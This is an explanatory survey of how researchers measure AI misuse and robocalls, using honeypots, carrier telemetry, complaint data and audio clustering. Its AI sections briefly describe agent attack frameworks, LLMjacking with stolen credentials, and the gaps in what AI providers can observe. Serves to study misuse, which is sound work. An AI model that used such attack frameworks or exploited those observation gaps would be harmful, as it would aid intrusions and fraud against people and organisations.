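# Measuring real-world AI misuse through honeypots and traffic telemetry

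## What misuse measurement tries to count

Misuse measurement tries to find out how often people use AI to defraud others, break into computers, or run AI services they have no right to use. Most of the systems involved are large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and produce text, code or instructions for tools. An AI agent is an LLM that a developer has connected to tools and runs in a loop so that it can act over many steps. Security researchers faced a similar problem earlier with telephone fraud. They set up phone numbers only to receive unwanted calls, analyzed telephone companies' records, and collected consumer complaints. Researchers are now developing similar methods for AI, but it is unsettled whether these can show how common misuse is and how it changes, or only that it exists.

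Public incident reports cannot establish whether AI misuse doubled in 2026. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public catalogue of cyberattacks with stated or credibly suspected AI use, lists 80 attacks for 2025 and more than twice as many, 177, for 2026 up to 17 November. But it counts published reports, and it cautions that these show what people noticed and wrote up. Of its 289 entries since 2023, 201 each rest on a single independent publisher, so a few security firms could change the total considerably just by publishing more. Official warnings do not provide a count either. On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned of attacks with autonomous AI tools but did not say how many there had been, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had referred to "numerous"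 incidents without separating attempts from break-ins.

### Existence, volume, prevalence and harm

"How much misuse is there?" can mean several things. The easiest version to answer is whether misuse occurs at all, because one well-documented case is enough. Microsoft linked the attack tool CyberStrikeAI to an intrusion at an internet provider, where the attackers planted remote-control scripts on three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). The Swiss count includes only confirmed attacks, so the actual total could be five or much higher.

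Volume is the number of events in a period. Prevalence is the share of a defined population (calls, accounts, conversations, attacks) that is misuse in a given period, and the size of that population is the denominator. A count without a denominator is not a rate. Harm is what the misuse cost, usually in money. These quantities need not move together, as an invented AI provider (a company that runs a model and serves it to users) can illustrate:

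| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations (denominator) | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Fraudulent conversations (volume) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Fraudulent share (prevalence) | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Victims' losses (harm) | $500,000 | $1,500,000 |

Volume doubled, prevalence fell by 60% and harm tripled. A police force would care about the increases in volume and harm, while someone judging the provider's safeguards would look first at the fall in prevalence.

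Real figures show a similar divergence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author works at an AI insurance company, built one index of AI incidents and one of AI usage for 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year while usage more than quadrupled, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80%. The ratio also fell in 44 of 45 versions that left out one or two data series. The remaining version drops news reports and lawsuits and keeps only what OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about matters such as banned accounts and moderated content, which is the material closest to misuse. In that version the ratio rises sharply. Trout and colleagues attribute the rise to missing 2023 data, and they are probably right, but that leaves only one year of growth to compare for misuse itself. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports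 grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. A modest change in how hard the company looked for violations could account for the difference.

Complaint data can measure volume, share and harm from a single source. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints tagged "AI related", or 2.2% of the 1,008,597 complaints made to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They account for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%. These figures cover only complaints, though, and many victims never file one. The tag also means only that the complaint refers to AI, so it could include a fraudulent investment in an AI company but would miss a cloned voice that the victim thought was real.

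Complaints mentioning AI make up $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may well be true, but the figures do not establish it, since many of the scams behind the other $8 billion could have been run without AI. The figures also do not show a trend. In the FBI report's three-year comparison for people aged 60 and over, the AI tag has no entries for 2023 or 2024. Complaints of all kinds rose by 17% from 859,532 in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*), so we would expect some growth in AI complaints even if their share stayed the same.

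Dividing one published number by another can also mislead when the two cover different things. *Robocalls* (Altwlkany, Merćep and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 2.56 billion US robocalls a month in 2025 and $1.1 billion in reported losses to phone fraud over the year. A robocall is an automated or semi-automated unsolicited call, which may be legal or fraudulent. Dividing the losses by the year's calls gives under four cents a call, but the call total includes legal robocalls, and the losses include scams by live callers. That average also doesn't reflect individual losses, since most calls cost the recipient nothing and the median reported loss was $1,835.

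For AI, there is often no suitable denominator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for autonomous vehicle accidents, which is sensible. For deepfakes, it substitutes the number of stars that GitHub users have given to open-source deepfake software. The paper also corrects for reporting delay, because incidents can enter a database months after they happen, so counts for the latest months are always too low. Governments might accept less than a rate. In the consultations behind *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), government participants showed strong interest, reasoning that even a lower bound on prevalence would help with risk assessment.

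### Honeypots and telemetry

Most direct observations come from honeypots and telemetry. A honeypot is a phone number, server or service with no legitimate use that researchers run to record whoever contacts it. In *Who's Calling?*, Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues (2020) ran one with up to 66,606 phone lines for 11 months, and their system answered and recorded callers on some of the lines. Telemetry means the records that a network or service produces in normal operation, such as a telephone company's call detail records, which give the numbers, time, duration and outcome of each call but not the audio.

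Honeypots and traffic telemetry complement each other. A honeypot's operator can study an entire interaction, but only with callers or attackers who happen to reach it. A fraudster working through a stolen list of bank customers will probably never dial an unassigned number. A telephone company has a record of every call it handles but usually doesn't know what the caller wanted. If a honeypot recording reveals that someone is using a certain number for a tax scam, the company can check its records to see how many other people were called from that number.

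A vantage point is a single source of observations, such as one honeypot, one company's records or one complaint database. Researchers' findings depend heavily on which vantage point they use. Nearly all earlier robocall research used North American data, so Altwlkany and colleagues set up more than 100,000 honeypot numbers across many countries before asking whether robocalls were a US problem.

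The unit of counting matters as much. A campaign is a set of calls, messages or attacks that share content and that analysts treat as one operation. The Hacker News reports that a China-based group known as Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in October 2026 with the help of ARTEX, an open-source AI tool for testing network defences, and planted malware at nine of them. This could be counted as one campaign, more than 200 attempts or nine intrusions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed AI agent failures, would give it a single record regardless of the number of victims, and disclaims any estimate of prevalence.

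A person or program must also decide which events count as misuse. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. In the invented provider's second year, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would catch 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent conversations. It would also flag about 5,000 of the nearly five million innocent ones. The raw number of flags would therefore be more than three times the number of fraudulent conversations, although statisticians can correct for this if they know both error rates.

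### The path of a phone call

What an observer can learn about a phone call depends on where along its path they observe it. A call begins with the caller's telephone company, the originating carrier. If the recipient is another company's customer, the call passes through one or more intermediate carriers to the terminating carrier, which connects it to the recipient. Prasad and colleagues explain that US carriers must keep records of the calls they originate or route, but need not publish them, and may not listen to their subscribers' conversations. Finding the source of a call therefore requires asking one carrier after another, a process called traceback.

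Caller ID, the number shown on the recipient's screen, is weak evidence of who is calling. Carriers set up calls with signalling protocols, chiefly SS7 on the traditional network and SIP for calls over the internet. Neither has a built-in way to authenticate the calling number because, as Altwlkany and colleagues point out, the telephone industry historically assumed that only trusted carriers would connect calls. In an internet call, the caller's own software fills in the "From" field, and many providers pass it on unchecked. This has a legitimate use, since a business may want every outgoing call to display its main switchboard number. But it also allows caller ID spoofing, in which a call displays a number other than the true one. Some robocallers copy the first six digits of the recipient's own number so that the call appears to come from a neighbour or the local school.

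US rules have required carriers to sign calls cryptographically since 2021, but the signatures cannot fully authenticate calls from abroad or calls that cross older equipment. Because of spoofing, counting phone numbers is also an unreliable way to count callers. Prasad and colleagues could not tell from the receiving end whether a caller was spoofing numbers or rotating through a large pool of rented real ones.

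### The path of an AI-assisted attack

The AI path runs from a user, who gives instructions to a model, to a target, which is a person or a computer. The model may run on an AI provider's computers or be self-hosted, which means the user runs a copy on machines they control. For a scam letter, the user copies the model's text and sends it. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, passes their output back to it and controls the loop. In the attack frameworks that The Hacker News describes, the operator sets a goal. The system then splits the goal into steps, runs tools such as network scanners, reads the results and chooses what to do next, working on many targets in parallel.

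| Party | Can observe | Usually cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| Originating carrier | Its customer's account, the number dialled, time and duration | What anyone said |
| Intermediate carrier | The displayed number and the carriers on either side | Who placed the call, what anyone said |
| Terminating carrier | The displayed number, its own subscriber, the carrier that delivered the call | Who placed the call, what anyone said |
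| Call recipient or phone honeypot | The displayed number and the whole conversation | The true number, the route |
| AI provider | The account, the prompts and replies, tool output that returns to the model | What happens outside the conversation, use of other models |
| Whoever runs the harness | Instructions, tool calls and results | Very little, but this is often the attacker |
| Supplier of a tool, such as an email service | The requests that reach its own service | The prompts, the wider plan |
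| Target or server honeypot | Incoming messages or connections and their apparent source | The prompts, the model, often whether AI was involved at all |

The middle of the phone path provides many records but little content. An AI provider can log what the user asked for, because the text passes through its own machines, but it mostly lacks data on outcomes. It may have a log of a convincing letter from a fake bank and never learn whether anyone sent it or paid. If the attacker runs a self-hosted model, no provider has a log.

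Even a complete log can link misuse to the wrong person, because intruders sometimes use stolen credentials to run an AI service on someone else's account. *AI Hacking Incidents* catalogues several cases of this practice, known as "LLMjacking", including one from February 2025 that involved a group called Storm-2139 and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The catalogue's evidence grades also depend on who can observe what. An entry is graded confirmed when a party with direct knowledge states that AI was used and has evidence such as provider telemetry or recovered prompts. It is graded strong when a credible outsider infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code. Only 146 of the 289 entries are confirmed.

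### Which activity counts as misuse

Misuse here means fraud, intrusion and the unauthorised use of AI services. It excludes propaganda, abusive imagery, and the accidents and malfunctions that general AI incident databases mix with deliberate acts. This definition is clear enough but hard to apply to traffic, which often doesn't show intent.

ARTEX shows why misuse is hard to count. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control consoles on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the tool was removed from GitHub. The researchers identified consoles by IP address, so the total doesn't measure how many people used the tool or how many attacks they carried out. Some of the consoles belong to researchers and to "red teams", specialists whom organisations hire to attack their own systems.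 A hired tester and a criminal can send identical traffic, and network sensors don't record the contract that distinguishes them. Phone researchers face the same problem, since school-closure announcements, political calls and some sales calls are unsolicited but legal in the United States. Honeypots help a little because nobody has an ordinary reason to contact one, but they still pick up researchers' internet scans, and phone honeypots also receive misdialled calls.

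## How phone-number honeypots count unwanted calls

When researchers began building large telephone honeypots in 2014, most public evidence about unwanted calls came from complaints. *Phoneypot* (Gupta, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) examined complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and to 800notes, a website where people report unknown callers. Many complaints came days or weeks after the first call, because people often waited until the same number had called several times. Others left out the time of the call or concerned email spam. Users of 800notes disagreed about whether one caller was a fraudster or a major bank. According to *Telephony Honeypots* (2014), guidance from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against messaging and phone abuse, 30% to 50% of complaints involved a spoofed caller ID, so those victims reported the wrong number.

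Phoneypot had 39,696 numbers, which a telecommunications provider supplied through Nomorobo, a company that blocks robocalls. The provider described the numbers as "dirty", meaning that customers had given them up because of unwanted calls. Phoneypot played a busy tone to every caller and stored only the calling number, the number called and the time. In 50 days it received 1,297,517 calls, or about 0.65 per number per day, from 252,621 different calling numbers.

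Complaints captured only a small part of this activity. One telemarketer, which 800notes users identified as a health-insurance scam, called Phoneypot 4,266 times while the FTC received 186 complaints about its number. A debt collector called 3,768 times and drew 89 complaints. Gupta and colleagues also found many cases in which a fraudulent number had called Phoneypot before anyone reported it to the FTC.

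M3AAWG hoped that such ratios would let researchers estimate how many calls a campaign made in total. Suppose a robocaller dials at random from 400 million numbers, 40,000 of which belong to a honeypot. The honeypot should receive one call in 10,000, so 100 recorded calls would imply about a million overall. This works only if the caller dials at random. The debt collector kept calling the same few lines, presumably looking for their previous owners, so multiplying its 3,768 calls by 10,000 would give a meaningless total.

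### How Prasad and colleagues set up their lines

Prasad and colleagues ran a larger honeypot for longer, in 2019–2020, and knew more about the history of its numbers. The telephone company Bandwidth supplied two kinds of numbers. "Abuse" numbers had either received so many unwanted calls that their owners returned them or belonged to spammers who placed calls from them. "Clean" numbers had no reported history of abuse, although some had belonged to earlier customers. The team started with 6,754 abuse numbers in February 2019 and had 9,071 after another delivery in April. By the end of July, it also had 57,535 clean numbers.

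The researchers never posted the numbers where callers might find them (a practice called seeding), and they made no outgoing calls. Anyone who reached a line had therefore dialled at random, used an old list or made a mistake.

Most lines rejected every call immediately but still recorded the caller's number, the number called and the time. On 3,000 randomly chosen lines, the system answered, waited two seconds and played a recording of a woman saying "Hello". In December 2019 the team added a second answering group, the 2,949 lines that had averaged at least one call a day, to look for scammers who hang up after one ring and hope the victim will call back an expensive number. Rejecting calls immediately would have made this check impossible, so these lines rang for 10 seconds before the system answered. The team found no such scammers in 35 days.

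Rejecting calls complicates the count because some callers' software redials automatically. The team therefore removed any repeat call between the same two numbers within 30 seconds. It kept later repeats, including 43,170 calls (2.9% of the total) that came 30 to 90 seconds after an earlier one. It classified these as suspected voicemail spam, in which a caller places two calls at once so that the second goes straight to voicemail. The cut-off partly determines whether a second call counts as an automatic redial or an attack.

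The number of lines also changed during the study, so the team took regular snapshots of the pool and adjusted its rates accordingly. Dividing the average of 4,137 calls a day by the final 66,606 lines would give a rate of one call per line every 16 days, which is far too low because most of the lines weren't in the pool in the spring.

### Call rates and storms

After these corrections, Prasad and colleagues counted 1,481,201 calls in 11 months and calculated that each line received one every 8.42 days. Lines with a history of abuse received calls about as often as clean lines, one every 9.44 days compared with one every 9.35 days.

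These three figures can't all be the same kind of average, because an overall average should lie between the averages of its two groups. The 8.42 figure probably averages the daily rates, so a spring day with a few thousand lines counts as much as an autumn day with 66,000. Giving each line equal weight on each day would produce about one call every 9.4 days, so the choice of average changes the result slightly.

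The number of calls also varied widely between lines. Clean lines received an average of about 20 calls, but a quarter received none. If callers had dialled at random, virtually every line would have received at least one, so some callers probably work from lists or concentrate on certain blocks of numbers. Gupta and colleagues had found a milder version of this pattern, with about 33 calls per number in blocks issued before 2004 and 28 in newer blocks.

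Weekly call volume was nearly flat. A straight line fitted to the weekly averages had a slope of −0.0002. If this is the weekly change in daily calls per line, volume fell about 8% over the study, or 4% after the team also removed an unusual peak in April. Prasad's dissertation, *Systems and Techniques to Characterize Robocalls* (2025), reports a slow decline over a longer period. Volume varied much more within each week, with 93% of calls arriving on weekdays.

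Individual lines could still receive sudden bursts of calls, which the team called storms. To find them, it calculated a z-score for each line and day, z = (x − μ)/σ, where x is the number of calls that day, μ is the line's daily average and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much its daily count varies. A day counted as a storm if the z-score was above 4 and the line received more than 24 calls. Without the second condition, two or three calls in a day could count as a storm on a line that rarely received any.

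The team found 648 storms on 223 lines. In the largest, one number received more than 1,400 calls in a day from over 750 displayed numbers. Most storms hit lines that did not answer, so there are no recordings to show whether a single operation was responsible. Phoneypot had recorded a clearer case: one toll-free line received about 1,500 calls in a day from two similar numbers, almost always exactly a minute apart. Gupta and colleagues considered this a denial-of-service attack, an attempt to make a line unusable by flooding it with calls.

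### Whether answering brings more calls

Phone users often hear that they shouldn't answer unknown callers, because answering shows that the number is active. Prasad and colleagues tested whether answering leads to more calls by first rejecting and then answering all calls to their first 3,000 answering lines. The average fell from 0.1027 calls per line per day when calls were rejected to 0.0944 when they were answered. A paired t-test, which compares each line with itself, gave a p-value of 0.0708, above the team's significance threshold of 0.01. If the test was two-sided, these figures would rule out a rise of more than about 3.5% at the 99% confidence level, assuming nothing else changed between the two periods.

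The experiment's main weakness is that every line went through the same two phases in the same order, and no separate group kept rejecting calls throughout. A general fall in robocalls that spring could therefore have hidden an increase caused by answering. The team called the experiment a randomised single-blind study, and it did choose the lines at random without the callers' knowledge, but it did not randomly assign some lines to answer calls and others to reject them.

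It is also unclear how long the answering phase lasted. The team describes six weeks of rejecting calls followed by six weeks of answering them, but the dates it gives, 17 February to 12 April 2019, cover less than eight weeks. Recording began on 31 March, so the answering phase may have lasted only 13 days. That might be too short for a robocaller to sell a list of active numbers and for the buyers to start calling them.

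The choice of lines may matter even more. Judging by the call counts, the clean numbers seem to have joined only at the end of July, in which case the test used only abuse numbers. Many robocallers probably had those on their lists already, so an answered call would have told them little. The experiment is decent evidence against a large, immediate effect on such numbers, but much weaker evidence about new ones. In their summary for the public, Prasad and colleagues conclude only that occasionally answering does not mean more robocalls, and they still advise caution.

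### Applying the rate to ordinary subscribers

One call every 8.42 days is about 43 calls per line a year (365 ÷ 8.42), or 39 with the alternative average. To use this as an estimate for an ordinary US subscriber in 2019, one would have to assume that:

- Callers dial unused numbers as often as used ones. Prasad and colleagues themselves note that many robocallers buy "hitlists" of active numbers.
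- The subscriber's number is no easier to find than a honeypot number. In practice, people give their numbers to shops, employers and websites.
- Carriers and phone apps block the same share of calls to both. The honeypot could not count calls that another carrier had already blocked.
- Callers treat a line that rejects them like a line with a person on it. Some may try again an hour later, and others may drop the number.
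- Every call to the honeypot was unwanted. A few were probably misdialled or meant for a previous owner, and the team did not estimate how many were public service announcements.
- The honeypot's numbers resemble the country's in age, area code and type of line, even though one company supplied them all.

The first two assumptions probably make 43 too low for most people, while misdialled calls and blocking by the subscriber's own carrier or apps inflate it. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.5 robocalls per person per month for 2025, or 90 a year. That is about twice the honeypot rate, but the year and method both differ, so the gap doesn't establish which assumption failed.

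The figure of 43 also includes calls that aren't scams. In its *Annual report 2025* (2026), Nomorobo classifies about 15% of the calls to its own honeypot as scams, down from over 20% in 2024. The company suggests that scammers may be moving to text messages, but an increase in sales calls would also reduce the share, even if the number of scam calls stayed the same.

### The international honeypot

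Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip used the company's phone numbers to compare the United States with other countries. Their honeypot collected 9,656,257 call records from 6 June 2025 to 14 February 2026, apart from breaks totalling about 87 days. For the main count, they kept only calls that the honeypot had rejected and that came from caller IDs appearing at least twice. This left 8,747,351 calls to numbers in 65 countries.

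The second filter protects people who dialled a wrong number, but it also removes robocallers who display a new number for every call. In the largest campaign that Prasad and colleagues recorded, 99.93% of the 6,055 calls had different caller IDs, so the filter could have deleted nearly all of them. However, the two filters together removed only 9% of the records, so the damage to the overall count is limited.

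On average, about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 numbers elsewhere were available. The US numbers received 95% of the calls:

| Honeypot | Numbers | Calls counted | Calls per number per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, 2014 | 39,696 | 1,297,517 | 0.65 |
| Prasad and colleagues, 2019–2020 | up to 66,606 | 1,481,201 | 0.12 |
| Altwlkany and colleagues, US, 2025–2026 | about 12,000 | 8,314,813 | 2.7 |
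| Altwlkany and colleagues, elsewhere, 2025–2026 | about 102,000 | 432,538 | 0.017 |

Altwlkany and colleagues calculate 692.6 calls per available US number over the whole period and 4.25 per number elsewhere, a ratio of about 163 to 1. The daily rates in the table use all 254 days, including the breaks. Counting only the roughly 167 active days would raise the US rate to 4.1 calls per number per day. The true rate for passive operation is higher still, because the honeypot answered calls on some of those days and the main count excludes answered calls.

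The comparison reverses when only numbers that received at least one call are counted. Those outside the United States averaged 44.8 calls, while US numbers averaged 34.6. However, only 9,656 numbers outside the United States received any calls, a small minority of the international lines. The authors rightly use the rate per available number, since leaving out the numbers that received no calls would hide most of the difference between the regions.

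Still, the US rate is hard to interpret. The calls reached 240,163 different US numbers, although the honeypot never had more than 15,344 available on any day. If both figures are right, the average US number spent no more than about 13 days in the pool. The paper doesn't explain this turnover, but numbers may have passed through the pool between paying customers, in which case some callers were trying to reach a previous holder.

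The table also can't be read as a history of US robocalls, because differences between the studies could account for much of the steep fall by 2019 and the 23-fold rise afterwards. Phoneypot used numbers that people had abandoned because of unwanted calls, and about a sixth of those numbers were toll-free. Prasad and colleagues removed automatic redials, but Altwlkany and colleagues do not describe doing so.

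British numbers received 217,787 calls, about half of all calls to numbers outside the United States, followed by Polish numbers with 58,356 and Canadian numbers with 33,373. The authors do not give the number of lines in each country, so these counts cannot be converted to calls per line. Britain's lead could simply mean that Infobip had more British numbers.

### Consent and the effect of a warning

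Recording calls raises legal difficulties that counting them does not. US federal law requires the consent of at least one party, and some states, including California, require everyone's. Gupta and colleagues did not record calls, partly to avoid these issues. Prasad and colleagues ran their honeypot in a state that requires only one party's consent, which they gave themselves as the recipients of the calls.

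Prasad and colleagues write that federal law takes precedence when a recorded call crosses state lines, while Gupta and colleagues point to a California Supreme Court ruling under which someone in a one-party-consent state who records a person in California must follow California's stricter rule. Because of spoofing, a honeypot operator often can't tell which state a caller is in, so the safest course is to tell every caller about the recording, as M3AAWG recommends for all recorded calls.

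Ethics reviewers also have to consider the occasional innocent caller. The review board at Prasad and colleagues' university exempted the study from further review, treating it as similar to observing people in public. The researchers argued that someone who calls huge numbers of strangers cannot reasonably expect privacy. That argument fits a robocaller better than a person who misdials. The team limited each recording to 60 seconds to collect less from innocent callers.

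Altwlkany and colleagues took more precautions. When their honeypot answered, it played a warning in the language of the country indicated by the caller's displayed number and gave the caller five seconds to hang up. They deleted recordings shorter than five seconds. They published only recordings that a person had checked, and deleted the unchecked ones after automated analysis.

The warning seems to have changed what the honeypot measured. After the team switched from rejecting calls to answering them, call volume dropped, sometimes to a tenth of its previous level. The team suspects that robocallers use answering-machine detection, software that judges from the sound whether a human has picked up. About three-quarters of the US recordings contained no speech, which is consistent with the callers' software waiting for a human voice. Similarly, nearly half of the calls that Prasad and colleagues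 recorded lasted less than a second.

This is reasonable evidence that callers check who or what answers, but it does not show that they are looking for researchers. The warning began, "You have dialed a number that is not in service", and a robocaller might remove a disconnected number from its list regardless of the recording. Part of the drop could also come from less redialling, since a rejected call can trigger several more attempts and an answered one usually won't. Calls fell by only 8% after Prasad and colleagues answered with a plain "Hello", so what the message says may matter more than answering itself. Altwlkany and colleagues would like permission to answer without a warning, which would help separate these explanations.

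US law restricts prerecorded calls to people who have not agreed to them. In 2025, Nomorobo sued the consumer finance company Synchrony over such calls to Nomorobo's honeypot. According to TCPAWorld's *DEAR LORD* (2025), Synchrony could owe about $1 million, at $500 per illegal call, if the court accepts that a honeypot operator can sue. A win for Nomorobo would give commercial operators a financial reason to attract calls, so researchers who use their data would need to know how each number had been advertised.

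### Calls that do not reach a honeypot

A honeypot of unused numbers misses callers who dial only numbers in use, as *SPAM over Internet Telephony and how to deal with it* (2008) pointed out. Adding more unused numbers helps catch small campaigns that dial at random, but not these callers.

Honeypots also miss calls that rely on leaked personal data. A criminal who has bought someone's name, phone number and a record of their recent purchases can make a far more convincing call than a robocaller can, but an unused number has no owner whose data could leak. This limits what researchers can learn from honeypots about who is at risk. Gupta and colleagues found no significant difference in calls between the five states with the largest share of elderly people and the rest. That result is weak evidence about whether scammers target the elderly, since they may choose individuals from a list and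 ignore area codes.

Researchers can seed honeypot numbers by deliberately exposing them to unwanted callers. M3AAWG suggests posting some numbers on social networks and disreputable websites, using others to call suspicious toll-free lines, and leaving a comparison group unadvertised. Comparing the calls each group receives would show whether callers collect numbers from those places. *Mobile Telephony Threats In Asia*, by the researchers behind the mobile-phone honeypot MobiPot, criticises Phoneypot for not actively inviting attackers and for not separating mobile numbers from landlines. But seeding makes the call rate depend on where and how often researchers advertise the numbers, so a seeded line is an even poorer guide than an unseeded one to what an average subscriber receives.

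Phone-number honeypots also miss calls made inside messaging apps, because these travel through the app's own service and cannot reach an unused number that has no account there. Some frauds begin on the phone network and then move to an app. Altwlkany and colleagues report that victims of phone fraud in Japan lost ¥141.42 billion (about $900 million) in 2025, typically after an international call that led to a video chat on the app Line. "WhatsApp" was also among the ten most common words in their Polish recordings. A honeypot that rejects the first call records only that someone called. Even one that can hold a conversation would need an account on the app, with a believable person behind it, to follow the fraud there.

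## How recorded calls are grouped into campaigns

Researchers can't tell how many operations are behind a honeypot's calls by counting the calls or the caller IDs, since robocallers spoof or rotate their numbers. In their 2020 study, Prasad and colleagues found that a group of calls playing the same recording had, on average, 84% as many caller IDs as calls. One robocaller impersonated the US Social Security Administration in 396 calls to the honeypot and displayed about 354 different numbers. Because the recording stayed the same from April 2019 to February 2020, the researchers could recognise all 396 calls as one campaign, whereas counting caller IDs would have suggested hundreds of small operations.

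Prasad and colleagues count calls as one campaign only if they play the same or nearly the same audio. They caution that a campaign may not correspond to one operator, since several operators may share a recording and one operator may use many. Grouping calls this way still helps enforcement, because investigators can trace a few calls from the worst campaigns instead of pursuing hundreds of disposable numbers.

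### Audio fingerprints

The 2020 study grouped recordings by audio fingerprinting, the technique that lets a phone app recognise a song from a short clip. The software, Echoprint, divides the sound into eight frequency bands and marks the loudness peaks in each. It then converts the time between successive peaks into short codes, about 48 per second of audio. Two copies of the same message share many codes even if a poor connection has added noise or lost some of the sound.

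The team compared each new recording with a database of earlier ones and linked any two that matched. Recordings linked directly or through other recordings formed a campaign, so two recordings could belong to the same campaign without matching each other.

To check the results, the team ran the software on 20,000 recordings from a robocall-blocking company and listened to 160 recordings from 30 of the campaigns it produced. Two of the 30 contained a misplaced call. But fingerprinting needed too much memory and computing time once the team had millions of calls to compare.

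### Embeddings and density clustering

In *Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points*, Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves (2024) replaced fingerprints with a faster method. They first discarded silent calls, keeping only those in which speech lasted at least five seconds and made up at least 10% of the recording. They chose these limits by estimating how long an English speaker takes to say a short, meaningful sentence.

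They then used WavLM, an AI model trained on recorded speech, to turn each recording into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. Recordings that sound similar have embeddings that lie close together. WavLM produces 768 numbers for each short stretch of a recording, so the team averaged these lists across all the stretches to get one embedding per recording, regardless of its length.

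A program called HDBSCAN then grouped the points by density, treating each crowded region as a cluster and marking points in sparse regions as outliers. Five hundred copies of the same message form a tight cluster, while a misdialled call is usually a lone point far from any other. The researchers didn't have to guess the number of campaigns beforehand. They dropped the outliers, which removed most misdialled calls but also any robocall script that reached the honeypot too few times to form a cluster.

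Finally, they transcribed the clustered calls with OpenAI's Whisper, which also identifies the language, and removed calls with fewer than 30 characters of text, such as fax tones and hold music. Because transcription comes last, its errors don't affect the clustering. This matters because Whisper can invent words when a recording is nearly silent. Altwlkany and colleagues found that "thank" was by far the most common word in US recordings with less than 25% speech, so they excluded those recordings from their analysis of call content.

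Prasad and colleagues compared the two methods on about 1,100 robocall recordings that the FTC had published:

| | Echoprint fingerprints | WavLM embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Share of calls grouped | 53.3% | 76.6% |
| Campaigns found | 165 | 145 |
| Calls in the largest campaign | 19 | 51 |
| Campaigns with no misplaced call ("cluster perfection") | 97.0% | 93.8% |
| Average share of a campaign's calls that belong there ("intra-cluster precision") | 98.8% | 97.8% |

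WavLM grouped 256 more calls than Echoprint, but nine of its campaigns contained a misplaced call, compared with five of Echoprint's. The additional calls are worth the additional errors for measuring robocalls, though an investigator preparing a court case might prefer Echoprint's groups because fewer of them contain errors.

Neither quality score counts the calls that a method should have grouped but didn't. The 23% of calls that WavLM left out could be one-off recordings or missing members of known campaigns. Nobody knows the true number of campaigns, so the team could not calculate the method's sensitivity. Reviewers raised this concern in comments published with the paper.

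### How many recordings remain

Most recordings never become part of a campaign:

| | 2020 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Calls answered and recorded | 146,300 | 2,302,606 |
| Recordings with enough speech | 54,504 | 588,097 |
| Outliers | 20,354 | 227,374 |
| Recordings grouped into campaigns | 34,150 | 360,723 |
| Campaigns | 2,687 | 43,822 |
| Average calls per campaign | 12.7 | 8.2 |

The silence filter removes far more calls than the clustering does. In the 2024 study, it discarded about three-quarters of the recordings, and only 16% of all answered calls ended up in a campaign. The campaigns therefore probably underrepresent robocallers whose software waits for a human reply before playing its message.

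The 2024 study found 16 times as many campaigns as the 2020 study, but this doesn't show that campaigns became more common, because it covered five years instead of 11 months and grouped the calls differently. The grouping method probably also explains why the largest campaign had 6,055 calls in the 2020 study but only a little over 3,000 in the 2024 study. The 2024 study used the same honeypot's recordings from April 2019 onwards, so it should include nearly all of those 6,055 calls. Presumably HDBSCAN split the old campaign or marked many of its calls as outliers, though Echoprint's chains of matches may also have joined several campaigns by mistake.

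### SnorCall's content labels

Clustering by sound does not reveal what the calls are about, so in *Diving into Robocall Content with SnorCall*, Prasad, Dunlap and colleagues (2023) built a system that labels campaigns by topic. Their honeypot answered 1,355,672 calls on 5,949 lines between January 2020 and November 2021. Using a method similar to the 2020 one, they grouped 232,723 of these calls into 26,791 campaigns. This total is not comparable with the 43,822 above because they clustered each month separately, so a recording used for six months could count as six campaigns.

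The team transcribed one randomly chosen call from each campaign. This saved money, but a single transcription error could mislabel a campaign with hundreds of calls.

To assign the labels, SnorCall uses Snorkel, a tool that combines many crude rules. For political calls, one rule might look for words such as "vote" or "election" and another for the name of a known politician. Each rule either votes for the label or abstains. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is, weights its vote accordingly and decides on the label. The researchers wrote rules for five topics, and needed only about 600 sorted transcripts to train the model for each. They then tested the labels against 300 transcripts that three of them had labelled by hand:

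| Topic | Calls | Share of English calls | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 57,839 | 25.5% | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Business listings | 24,316 | 10.7% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Political | 11,727 | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Tech support scams | 8,402 | 3.7% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Social Security | 8,292 | 3.7% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Precision here is the share of campaigns labelled with a topic that belong to it. Prasad and colleagues also report accuracy of 90% to 100%, but mostly because it is easy to recognise when a transcript is not about a rare topic. The perfect score for Social Security is based on seven transcripts. SnorCall labelled 1,260 campaigns as business listings, which are offers to improve a company's position in online search results. At a precision of 0.64, only about 800 of those labels would be correct. The team's more specific findings are more reliable than the totals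 because the team checked transcripts for them by hand.

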